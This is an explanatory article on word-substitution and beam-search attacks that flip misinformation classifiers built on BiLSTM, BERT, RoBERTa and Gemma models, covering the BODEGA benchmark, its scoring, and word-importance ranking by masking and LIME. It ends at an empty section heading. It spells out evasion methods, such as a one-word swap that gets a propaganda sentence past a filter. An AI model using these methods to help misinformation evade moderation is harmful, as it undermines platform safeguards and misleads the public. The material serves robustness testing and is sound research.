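# Word-Substitution and Beam-Search Attacks on Misinformation Classifiers

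## Credibility classifiers and how they are attacked

A credibility classifier is a program that estimates whether a text is credible. Researchers have built such classifiers to detect fake news, propaganda, false claims and rumours, and social media platforms use text classifiers to moderate users' posts. A word-substitution attack replaces one or a few words in a text to reverse the classifier's decision while keeping the message the same for a human reader. The attacker must find suitable replacements among a very large number of possible ones. One of the most successful published methods for finding them is beam search, which develops several altered texts in parallel and keeps only the most promising ones after each change.

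A credibility classifier takes a single sentence, a news article or a whole thread of posts and computes a score, usually the probability that the text is non-credible. It returns the label 1 (non-credible) if the score is above a threshold, typically 0.5, and 0 (credible) otherwise. The score is much more useful to an attacker than the label, because almost every change of wording shifts the score a little, while the label changes only when the score crosses the threshold.

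Some platforms use classifiers to sort posts for human moderators, and some let software act alone. A forum write-up from the UK government (2021) described algorithms as essential to moderation, both for blocking copies of banned material and for detecting new forms of misinformation. Platforms have automated more since then. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites a *Financial Times* report that by June 2026 large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, with a goal of 90% or more for some categories by the end of the year. According to the trade site Global Dating Insights, software acted on 93.8% of violating content on TikTok in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025. These figures cover all kinds of violations, and misinformation may be a small part of them.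 When Meta (2026) announced its new enforcement systems, its examples were scams and illegal content.

When a filter rejects a post, its author can easily reword it and try again. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, imagine a foreign actor who wants to cause panic with the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" (a 2020 campaign in Poland spread similar messages). If a filter blocks the headline, the actor can replace "approaching" with "coming". Measuring a classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of texts doesn't show how it would handle the reworded version.

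### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be a text, y its correct label, and f the classifier under attack, called the victim, which returns the label f(x). An adversarial example is an altered text x* that stays close to x in meaning and still has the correct label y, but for which f(x*) ≠ f(x). Przybyła and colleagues write the attacker's whole procedure as a function m, with x* = m(x). In practice, the attacker usually generates many variants of x, submits each one to f (each submission is a query), and keeps the best.

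Running f on x* shows whether the decision flipped. The correct label of x* is harder to establish, because only a person can judge it and an evaluation may involve thousands of altered texts. BODEGA, the benchmark that Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion built for attacks on misinformation classifiers, therefore measures similarity automatically and assumes that a text very similar to the original keeps its label. Most published success rates depend on this assumption.

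Adversarial examples became prominent in image recognition. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that specially computed noise, barely visible to a person, could change a neural network's decision about a picture. Changes to text are harder to hide, because even the smallest possible edit, which swaps, adds or drops one character, is visible to readers. They are also harder to compute. An attacker with access to an image classifier's weights can calculate the direction in which each pixel value should move and take a small step that way. The same calculation is possible for text, because language models represent words as vectors, but the resulting point normally lies between words and corresponds to none of them. Some researchers then take the nearest real word. Most edit only actual text from the start and try out variants, which turns the attack into a search problem.

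### Changing characters, words or sentences

Character-level attacks change how words are spelled. DeepWordBug, published in 2018, substitutes, removes, inserts or reorders characters so that an important word becomes one the classifier has no representation for. Other attacks use look-alike symbols, writing "ca||" for "call". These edits leave the text nearly intact for a human reader, but in the BODEGA tests DeepWordBug flipped far fewer decisions than the better word-level attacks.

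Word-level attacks replace whole words. Older methods take synonyms from a thesaurus. BERT-ATTACK (2020) instead uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in a hidden word from its context, and takes the words the model ranks as likely in that position. The beam-search attacks belong to this family. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), Fazla, Krauter and colleagues also let the search delete a word or leave it unchanged.

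Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the text. SCPN, a 2018 system that rewrites the entire text with a purpose-built neural network, did poorly in BODEGA. Przybyła and colleagues attribute this to the fact that making small local edits can produce many more variants to try than rewriting everything at once.

### A worked example

One sentence in BODEGA's propaganda data opens with "Despite the hysteria of the left" and claims that the Trump administration has been nothing but firm with Russia. Annotators had found a propaganda technique in it, so its label is y = 1. Przybyła and colleagues gave the sentence to a BiLSTM, a small neural network, which classified it correctly with 94.76% certainty. They then ran BERT-ATTACK, which after 26 reformulations produced a version that changed only "Despite" to "Given". The BiLSTM labelled this version "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty.

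Replacing "despite", a word with no political content, lowered the probability of propaganda from 94.76% to 45.35%, just below the threshold.

The new sentence is very plausibly still propaganda, because it keeps the loaded phrase about hysteria and the assertion about Russia. But changing "despite" to "given" alters the logic. The hysteria was originally set against the administration's firmness and is now offered as a reason for it, which reads a little oddly. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good-quality adversarial example because the change in meaning is small. That seems fair for a label that depends on manipulative language, but it would be less obviously fair if the task were to decide whether the sentence is true.

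### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how each part of the input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Fazla and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only the predicted label and use "grey-box" for those who also see the probabilities. Other authors call both situations black-box.

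BODEGA assumes grey-box access. The attacker can obtain the label and score for any text, and has the victim's training and test data and a general description of its architecture (for instance, a BERT model with a classification layer on top), but not its weights. Przybyła and colleagues consider white-box access unrealistic because platforms seldom publish their models and probably update them often. They find strict black-box access too restrictive because so many developers build on the same few pretrained models that an outsider can guess a good deal about the design.

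It is doubtful that a real attacker could see the classifier's score. Platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, as the BODEGA paper acknowledges, though it suggests that regulation such as the EU's Digital Services Act may change this. BODEGA also sets no limit on queries, whereas a real platform would block someone who submitted thousands of variants of one post, as *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) points out. An attacker who has the training data could get round both obstacles by training a substitute classifier and querying it privately, but a text that flips the substitute's decision might not flip the original's. Only the classifier's developer is certain to have both scores and unlimited queries, so grey-box results are most directly informative about what a developer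 would find in testing before release.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds whenever the classifier's decision changes, in either direction, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular outcome. In BODEGA's targeted setting, the attacker works only on non-credible texts that the victim classifier has correctly flagged, and tries to get them past the filter. This is the case that matters to someone spreading misinformation. An untargeted success may not help them, because it may make the victim flag a credible text, or correctly flag a non-credible one it had missed. Fazla and colleagues ran their attack untargeted, so their success rates include all these kinds of changes.

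### The five tasks

BODEGA began with four tasks. In 2024, the InCrediblAE shared task (a research competition on common data) added a fifth, on COVID-19, and six teams attacked the same classifiers. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the data. Each task is a yes-or-no decision and has an attack set, a few hundred texts kept out of training for attackers to modify.

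| Task | Texts | Meaning of label 1 | Average length in words | Attack set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | News articles from a SemEval-2019 corpus | The outlet is hyperpartisan | 314 | 400 |
| Propaganda | Single sentences from news articles, SemEval-2020 | The sentence contains a propaganda technique | 22 | 416 |
| Fact checking | Claims with Wikipedia evidence, from FEVER | The evidence refutes the claim | 47 | 405 |
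| Rumours | Twitter threads about six news events | The first post lacks a reliable source | 146 | 415 |
| COVID-19 misinformation | Tweets | The tweet supports a known false claim | 43 | 595 |

The lengths come from Fazla and colleagues. Their word count for the COVID-19 tweets is suspect because they also list an average of 132 characters for the same texts, or about three characters per word. Their main text gives 1,972 words for news articles, but 1,972 is the character count.

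In the hyperpartisan news task, each article takes its label from its news site, which journalists from BuzzFeed and the website MediaBiasFactCheck.com rated for bias. Left-wing and right-wing partisanship count alike, and even a sober report from a partisan site is labelled non-credible. The classifier cannot check facts and can only pick up the writing style typical of such sites. Rewording an article does not change where it was published, so on a literal reading its correct label can never change. The requirement that an adversarial example keep its original label therefore rules out no rewrites, and only the similarity of the two texts limits what the attacker can change.

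The propaganda data are finer-grained. Professional annotators marked passages in 371 newspaper articles that used any of 14 techniques, including name-calling, flag-waving and straw-man arguments. For BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues split the articles into sentences and gave label 1 to each sentence that overlapped with a marked passage. A sentence with label 1 can still be true. The sentences average about 22 words, so replacing one word changes a sizeable part of the text.

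In fact checking, the classifier instead receives a one-sentence claim joined to passages from Wikipedia and decides whether the passages support the claim. In one example, the claim is that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica, and the evidence mentions estimated sales of 140 million worldwide. BODEGA leaves out the original FEVER data's third label, which was for claims that the evidence could not settle. Even a small edit, such as changing a year or name, can turn a true claim into a false one, and then the victim classifier is right to change its decision.

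The attacker in this task may edit the evidence as well as the claim. In one successful attack on the BiLSTM, BERT-ATTACK left the claim "Sabbir Khan directed a movie" unchanged and replaced a comma in the Wikipedia passage with a question mark. Przybyła and colleagues defend the rule by pointing out that people do tamper with Wikipedia, from vandalism to entire hoax articles. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) also lists "evidence poisoning" among current threats. But someone posting a false claim on a platform would have to edit Wikipedia and have the edit survive until the fact-checking system retrieved the page. This is much harder than rewording the post, so a success rate that includes edits to the evidence overstates what such a person could do.

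A similar objection applies to rumours. Each text in this task is a whole Twitter thread, with the first post and its replies joined together, and the attacker may alter any of it. Someone with anonymous accounts can add replies but cannot rewrite other people's. The label depends on the source of the first post, and a rumour may later turn out to be true. All the threads in the attack set concern the 2015 attack on *Charlie Hebdo*. The training threads concern five other events, such as the Boston marathon bombings and the Germanwings crash, so the victim classifiers must handle a new subject even when the text is unaltered.

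For the COVID-19 task, annotators judged whether a tweet supports a known false claim, such as that N95 masks block few if any virus particles. Tweets that contradict the claim, question it, merely comment on it or are unrelated to it have label 0. The training set has only 1,130 tweets, compared with 172,763 claims for fact checking.

### The victims

The BiLSTM is the smallest victim, with about one million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It is a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, once forwards and once backwards. For BODEGA, it was trained from scratch on each task's data. BERT is a masked language model that Google released in 2018, already trained on a large body of general text. BODEGA uses its smaller "base" version, fine-tuned (trained further) on each task. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B are generative language models that Google released in 2024,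 with roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters. To save computing power, they were fine-tuned by adjusting only a small number of added weights.

Przybyła and colleagues report the F-scores of these four classifiers without attacks. The F-score combines the share of flagged texts that are non-credible with the share of non-credible texts that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
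|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Propaganda | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fact checking | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

These classifiers are mediocre outside fact checking, so a fair number of untargeted flips must change decisions that were already wrong. The victim in the "Despite" example, the BiLSTM for propaganda, has the lowest score in the table, so generalising from that example to stronger models would require further evidence.

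It is hard to say how closely the victim models resemble the systems platforms run. The BODEGA paper predicts that weaknesses found in a fine-tuned BERT will recur in other classifiers built on BERT, which is reasonable. It is much less clear that they recur in the large language models Meta now uses. Platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them, according to an October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that Wallace cites.

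InCrediblAE kept the BiLSTM and BERT, left out the Gemma models and added a victim classifier meant to be harder to attack. This was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which the organisers, Przybyła and colleagues, had trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. They revealed it to the teams only one week before the deadline, but the teams still found adversarial examples for nearly all of the texts.

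## How the success of an attack is scored

An attacker wants to flip the victim's decision while staying close to the original text. These aims conflict because bigger changes flip more decisions but preserve less of the message. In the BODEGA tests, the paraphrasing system SCPN flipped 82% of decisions on hyperpartisan news, not far below BERT-ATTACK's 90%. But the average character similarity between SCPN's articles and the originals was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were useless to anyone who wanted to spread the original story.

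Most researchers set a minimum similarity and count the flips. BODEGA instead requires a flip and measures the similarity.

### Fixing a similarity threshold

The researcher usually chooses a similarity measure and a threshold, and the attack discards every altered text that scores below the threshold. The researcher then reports either the success rate or the accuracy under attack, which is the share of texts that the victim still classifies correctly after the attack. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) trained BERT to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. Its accuracy was 91.54% on the original sentences and 6.59% under TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms.

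If the attacker skips texts that the victim already gets wrong, accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy times (1 − success rate). TextFooler's success rate here was therefore 1 − 6.59/91.54, or about 93%. The formula fails for BODEGA's untargeted attacks, because they also turn wrong decisions into right ones. An attacker who flipped every decision of a classifier with 70% accuracy would reduce its accuracy to 30%, but the formula would give zero.

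The threshold greatly affects the measured success rate. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, and tightened its thresholds until people on average agreed that they did. The thresholds are set on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction (1 means exactly the same). The tightened version required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors of the old and new word and at least 0.98 between the vectors of the original and altered text. It also rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word threshold, the IMDB figure rose to 87.1%.

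A particular threshold for credibility is even harder to justify. Przybyła and colleagues ask how many words can be swapped in a real news piece before it loses credibility, and they think finding an acceptable threshold for each task would require a study with human annotators. The tasks also differ too much to share a threshold. No rewording can change the label of a hyperpartisan article, but changing 1986 to 1987 can make a true claim false. A threshold strict enough to exclude that one-digit change would also exclude almost every other edit.

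### The BODEGA score

BODEGA has no minimum similarity. For an original text x and an altered text x*, the score is

BODEGA score = flip × semantic similarity × character similarity

The flip factor is 1 if f(x*) ≠ f(x). Otherwise it is 0, including when the attack finds no adversarial example at all.

BODEGA measures semantic similarity with BLEURT, a neural network designed to rate machine translations and other generated text against a reference sentence. BLEURT returns about 1 for identical sentences and about 0 for unrelated ones. Its training data included sentences that contradict each other, so its score should fall when a small edit, such as adding "not", reverses the meaning. Because BLEURT works on single sentences, BODEGA's software splits both versions of a longer text into sentences, pairs up the sentences that differ least in their characters, and averages the BLEURT scores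 over the pairs. BLEURT occasionally returns values below 0 or above 1, which the software clips to 0 or 1.

In fact checking, the software splits the text only into claim and evidence. If the semantic similarity score is an equally weighted average of the two parts, an attack that completely changes the claim's meaning but leaves the evidence unchanged can still score around 0.5.

Character similarity uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other:

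character similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance) / (length of the longer text)

Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six edits: deleting D, e and s, replacing p with G, replacing t with v, and adding n. The original sentence from the propaganda task has 131 characters and the altered one has 129, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131 = 0.954. The same swap in a 1,972-character news article would give 0.997. The character factor therefore matters much more for single sentences than for articles.

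Suppose BLEURT scores the two sentences at 0.72, the average for BERT-ATTACK's successes against this classifier on this task. The full score is then 1 × 0.72 × 0.954 = 0.69. If the classifier had still labeled the altered sentence propaganda, even with 51% confidence, the score would have been 0 × 0.72 × 0.954 = 0. A set of one such success and one such failure would have a BODEGA score of 0.34.

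Even excellent attacks score well below 1. DeepWordBug's successful attacks on news articles changed less than 1% of the characters on average, but their semantic similarity averaged only 0.78. BODEGA scores are therefore more useful for comparing attacks on the same task than for judging how close an attack is to perfect.

Because BODEGA has no threshold, it only lowers the score of a text whose meaning has changed, perhaps not by much, whereas a success rate with a strict threshold excludes the text. BODEGA also multiplies the two similarities with equal weight. Przybyła and colleagues suggest weighting the factors by type of text, with weights based on human judgements. The organisers of InCrediblAE ranked the six teams by their average BODEGA score over 15 combinations of task and victim, but they also had people rate a sample of the altered texts, and some of those ratings contradicted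 the score.

### Why the reported averages do not multiply to the score

Przybyła and colleagues report the BODEGA score alongside the success rate and the average semantic and character similarities. Multiplying the other three figures does not generally give the BODEGA score, because the benchmark multiplies the values for each text and then averages the products.

Take two successful attacks, one with both similarities at 0.9 and the other with both at 0.3. Their scores are 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45. But each similarity averages 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.6 is only 0.36. In general, for semantic similarity s and character similarity c over the successful attacks,

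average of (s × c) = (average of s) × (average of c) + covariance of s and c

The covariance is positive when texts that keep more of their characters also keep more of their meaning. SCPN's targeted attacks on the BiLSTM propaganda classifier had a success rate of 0.98, a semantic similarity of 0.37 and a character similarity of 0.48. The product of these three numbers is 0.17, but the reported BODEGA score is 0.20. For BERT-ATTACK in the same test, the product is 0.65 and the score is 0.66, a difference that rounding could explain.

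The two average similarities cover only the texts whose decision flipped, so they can mislead when used to compare attacks. Against Gemma 7B on fact checking, DeepWordBug had a higher semantic similarity than BERT-ATTACK (0.81 versus 0.72), but it flipped only 6% of the decisions, or about 24 texts, while BERT-ATTACK flipped 85%. Those 24 may have been the easiest texts to flip, where BERT-ATTACK also needed only a small change.

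Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, deal with this problem by leaving an attack out of the quality comparison if its success rate is more than 20 percentage points below the others'. In one of their tests on news topics, TextFooler changed only 6% of the words, compared with 14% for their own attack, but it succeeded on only 16% of the texts, compared with 78% for theirs.

### Other measures

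Papers on word substitution usually report several simpler measures as well.

The word substitution rate, or perturbation rate, is the share of words that the attack changed. For the "Despite" sentence, it is 1 in 23, or 4.3%. The rate is the same whether the attack replaces "homes" with "houses" or with "tanks".

Sentence-encoder similarity is meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning. A neural network, often Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a vector, and the researcher computes the cosine similarity between them. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that neither this measure nor BERTScore, which compares texts using BERT's word vectors, reliably reflects the quality of adversarial examples. BERTScore can stay high when an adjective is replaced with its opposite, and BERT handles negation poorly.

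Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, typically GPT-2. If the model gives the n words (or pieces of words) of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on what came before,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (log p₁ + … + log pₙ))

A text in which every word had a probability of 1/100 would have a perplexity of 100. A sharp rise in perplexity after an attack suggests that the new wording is unnatural. Some papers also use a program such as LanguageTool to count the grammatical errors an attack introduces. Both measures assess only fluency, so a sentence can score well even if it says the opposite of the original.

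The number of queries per text measures the efficiency of an attack. Przybyła and colleagues average it over all attacked texts, whereas Wang and Lin define it as the average number needed for a successful attack. An average over successes alone will often be lower, because many attacks try the most variants on texts where they fail. BODEGA reports the number of queries but does not include it in the score.

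### Comparing attacks under the same constraints

Two open-source toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, let researchers run many published attacks on the same victims. In *TextAttack* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues divide every attack into four components. The goal function decides whether the output counts as a success, and the constraints decide which altered texts are acceptable. The transformation proposes changes, and the search method decides which of them to try and keep. They rebuilt 16 attacks in this way, including these three:

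| Component | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Constraints | Word-vector distance, same part of speech, sentence-encoder similarity | Sentence-encoder similarity, maximum number of changed words | Word-vector similarity, same part of speech, maximum number of changed words |
| Transformation | Nearby words in a vector space that separates synonyms from antonyms | Words predicted by BERT | Words chosen from the victim's gradients |
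| Search | Greedy, most important words first | Greedy, most important words first | Beam search |

HotFlip was the only one of the 16 to use beam search, and it needs white-box access to calculate the gradients.

OpenAttack, which appeared in 2021, has 15 attacks, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022). It supports Chinese as well as English and can run attacks in parallel. BODEGA is built on it. Wang and Lin found in January 2025 that TextAttack had no attacks from 2021 or later and that OpenAttack had none from after 2020. A classifier that withstands every attack in both collections may still fail against newer ones.

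Splitting attacks into components lets researchers change one and keep the others fixed. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the most promising texts. But TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. Morris and colleagues tested both search methods under the same constraints on 1,000 film reviews. With TextFooler's loose constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%, though the genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries. With tighter constraints, the success rates fell to 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. TextFooler's higher published success rate was therefore due to its looser constraints rather than a better search. The constraints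 had a much larger effect on success rates than the search method did, about 80 points compared with at most four.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, reached the same view with beam search. They define the search space as all the altered texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts before constraints apply. For a 22-word sentence with ten replacements per word, that is about 8 × 10²². Looser constraints enlarge the space and make the attack more likely to find a flip. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, beam search with a beam size of 8 succeeded on 42.7%, 67.3% or 95.6% of texts, depending on which of three combinations of replacement source and constraints they used. They conclude that researchers should test a new search method in the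 search space of the method it is supposed to beat.

Przybyła and colleagues ran nearly all the attacks in BODEGA with their default settings, so each kept its own transformation and constraints. The similarity factors lower the score of an attack with loose constraints, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on success rates alone. But the score measures the complete attack, so it can show that beam search, for example, is better than greedy search only if the two attacks are otherwise the same.

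### Standards proposed since 2025

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which covers adversarial tests in general, notes that researchers still use different models, success criteria and computing budgets. It describes robustness curves as an alternative to a single threshold. These curves plot a model's accuracy against the amount of change allowed, and a stronger attack makes the curve fall faster. For text, the horizontal axis could be the minimum similarity to the original, and readers could pick the threshold they find defensible. This would suit credibility tasks well, though the curves would have the flaws of whichever similarity measure was used.

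The success rate also depends on which texts are attacked. Wang and Lin want researchers to attack entire test sets instead of small samples. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which replicated tests on hate-speech detectors, reports that attacks were consistently more effective on the original study's sample than on a new one. BODEGA's attack sets have about 400 texts per task, so a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points from sampling alone.

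Other recent proposals try to check directly whether the original label is still correct after a text is altered. Guo and colleagues gave altered texts to GPT-4o and measured how often it chose the original label. It did so for 66% of film reviews altered by their own attack and 92% of unaltered reviews. The drop could mean that many of the alterations changed the sentiment, or that they fooled GPT-4o, since the same attack flipped 72% of decisions when it targeted a version of GPT-4o.

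Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, propose a stricter test for fact checking. Unlike in BODEGA, the attacker may rewrite only the claim, which is always a false one, and not the evidence. Their software breaks the claim into subject, relation, object and modifiers such as dates and quantities. It then checks whether each original statement still follows from the rewritten claim. The validity-aware success rate is

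(1/N) × Σ (flip × validity)

where N is the number of false claims that the victim originally classified correctly, and validity is 1 if the rewrite preserves the whole original claim and 0 if not. In one example, the claim dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, and the evidence gives 2007. A rewrite that moves the film to 2007 flips the decision but earns nothing, because it no longer makes the false claim.

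In the most extreme case, where language models had rewritten claims by removing or weakening details, the ordinary success rate was 78.40% and the validity-aware rate was 0.27%. Word-substitution attacks make much smaller changes, so their success rates are probably less inflated, but swapping a year or a name also changes the claim and makes the rewrite invalid. The validity check agreed with human annotators on 87.5% of 400 pairs, but the annotators judged about a fifth of the rewrites it accepted to be invalid. The check also requires a definite claim to preserve, which makes it hard to apply to propaganda techniques or the style of a partisan news site.

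## Choosing which words to change and what replaces them

Before searching for a combination of changes, an attack needs an order in which to try the words and a list of candidates (possible replacements) for each one. The two versions of the beam-search attack BeamAttack differ on both points. Zhu, Zhao and Wu published the original in 2023. Fazla and colleagues wrote the extended version, which three of them had first entered in InCrediblAE as team TextTrojaners. Both versions take most of their parts from the older attacks PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK.

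### Scoring the importance of a word

An importance score estimates how much one word contributes to the victim's decision. The attacker takes the word out, submits the text again and notes how far the probability of the original label falls. For a text x with original label y and a word w,

I(w) = p_y(x) − p_y(x without w)

where p_y is the probability that the victim gives to y. Suppose the victim gives a sentence a propaganda probability of 0.95, and 0.70 once "hysteria" is gone. The importance of "hysteria" is then 0.25. A negative score means that the word counted against the label. Scoring every word takes one query per word plus one for the original text, or 23 queries for a 22-word sentence and 315 for an average article in the hyperpartisan news task.

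Attacks remove the word in different ways. TextFooler (Jin et al., *Is BERT Really Robust?*, 2019) deletes it, BERT-ATTACK replaces it with a mask token, and the original BeamAttack replaces it with an unknown-word token.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, also subtract logits instead of probabilities. A logit is the raw score a classifier computes for a label before converting all the labels' scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probability depends on the difference between the two logits, so ranking words by only one logit can give a different order than ranking them by probability. Fazla and colleagues give the BERT-ATTACK formula and call their method "logit-based", but the pseudocode in their team's earlier paper, *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024), subtracts probabilities.

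Sometimes taking out a single word is enough to flip the label. Zhu, Zhao and Wu (2023), in *BeamAttack*, follow TextFooler in giving such words a bonus. If the label changes from y to z,

I(w) = [p_y(x) − p_y(x without w)] + [p_z(x without w) − p_z(x)]

The second bracket is the amount by which the new label's probability rises. It matters when there are three or more labels. Suppose a victim gives three labels the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Removing word A changes them to 0.36, 0.39 and 0.25, which flips the label. Removing word B changes them to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which doesn't. The basic formula still ranks B higher (0.06 against 0.04). Adding the second bracket raises A's score to 0.08, which puts it above B.

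On credibility tasks, the extra term doesn't change the order of the words. There are only two labels, so any probability one loses goes to the other. The second bracket therefore equals the first, and the score doubles. The words whose scores double were already at the top, because only they push the probability of the original label below 0.5. The extended BeamAttack omits the term, with no disadvantage on the BODEGA tasks.

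TextFooler and the original BeamAttack then remove stop words, such as "the" and "when", from the ranking because replacing them tends to make sentences ungrammatical. BERT-ATTACK keeps only a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked words.

The ranking makes a large difference when the attack may change only a few words. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%, but when Jin and colleagues had it change the same share of words chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Li and colleagues reversed the order in BERT-ATTACK, so that it started with the least important words. On a task where BERT must decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 27.2%. This effect was smaller, probably because the attack could compensate by changing more words (15.0% instead of 8.8%). The attacked sentences are also short, so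 even with the worst order the attack soon reaches a word that matters.

All these formulas test one word at a time, so they can miss words that have the same effect. For example, a post might contain two loaded words, either of which is enough for the victim to flag it. The victim gives a probability of 0.90 with both words present, 0.88 with either one missing and 0.20 with both missing. Each word then has an importance of only 0.02, although removing both would reverse the decision.

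### How LIME estimates importance

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes out several words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to help people understand why a classifier made a particular decision. An attacker can use the same explanation to find the words worth changing. For a text of n words, LIME works as follows:

1. It makes many altered copies of the text. For each copy, it draws a random number of words to keep and then picks those words at random.
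2. It submits every copy to the victim and records the probability of the original label.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original text.
4. It fits a linear model to the results. Each copy is described by n values z₁ to zₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME chooses the coefficients β so that β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ comes as close as possible to the recorded probabilities, with errors on high-weight copies counting more.
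5. The coefficient βᵢ is the importance of word i.

The two loaded words in the example can be kept or removed in four combinations. If all four had equal weight, the fitted coefficient for each word would be 0.35 instead of 0.02. LIME would give more weight to the copies missing only one of the words, so the actual coefficients would be lower, but the pair would still stand out.

The drawback is that the copies are random, so two runs on the same text can produce different rankings. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weights made LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty from sampling is too large to ignore. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still lists instability across repeated runs as a known problem.

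More copies would make the ranking steadier, but each copy requires a query. LIME's default is 5,000 copies per text. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut this to 500 and saw little harm on short texts, though they warned that it might work less well on longer ones. Using a tenth of the copies roughly triples the random error in the coefficients (the factor is the square root of ten). For a 314-word news article, 500 copies is fewer than two per coefficient.

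### LIME against masking in the extended BeamAttack

Fazla and colleagues ran the extended BeamAttack with both rankings in seven settings. Within each setting, everything except the ranking was the same.

| Task and victim | BODEGA score, LIME | BODEGA score, masking | Queries per text, LIME | Queries per text, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, BiLSTM | 0.751 | 0.764 | 2,597 | 1,549 |
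| Hyperpartisan news, BiLSTM | 0.891 | 0.903 | 1,529 | 666 |
| Rumours, BERT | 0.538 | 0.687 | 16,343 | 5,947 |
| Fact checking, BERT | 0.804 | 0.779 | 5,520 | 733 |
| Fact checking, RoBERTa | 0.811 | 0.811 | 557 | 112 |
| COVID-19, RoBERTa, wide search | 0.486 | 0.585 | 9,714 | 5,505 |
| COVID-19, RoBERTa, narrow search | 0.550 | 0.532 | 1,858 | 973 |

LIME scored higher in three settings, one of them by only 0.0005, and used more queries in all seven. On fact checking with BERT, attacks using either ranking changed the classifier's prediction on every text, and LIME scored higher because its altered texts stayed slightly closer to the originals. On rumours, the altered texts were almost equally similar to the originals, but the success rate was 70% with LIME and 90% with masking.

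These differences are reported to three decimal places, but they are less reliable than that. Fazla and colleagues chose their settings on subsets of 10 to 50 texts, and several of the comparisons probably come from such subsets. For example, the masking run for the wide COVID-19 search has exactly the same figures as a run that they list elsewhere as covering ten tweets. If the rumour test also used ten threads, LIME lost by two threads.

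LIME's query count on fact checking with BERT is probably inflated as well. LIME used about 4,800 more queries than masking, which is close to its default of 5,000 copies. Against RoBERTa on the same task, the gap was about 450, close to the reduced number of 500. The final run on fact checking with BERT also used LIME, but the whole attack took 1,391 queries per text, so it can't have used 5,000 copies.

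Fazla and colleagues conclude that BERT and RoBERTa are generally more vulnerable to the LIME ranking on fact checking and hyperpartisan news. For fact checking, their evidence is one clear win for LIME and one tie. For news, they report only one comparison, with the BiLSTM as the victim, and LIME lost. They still used LIME for news against both BERT and RoBERTa in the final runs, although news articles are the longest texts in BODEGA and 500 copies are least likely to be enough for them. They chose masking in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and victim, which seems the right default given how much computation LIME needs.

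### Candidates from dictionaries and word vectors

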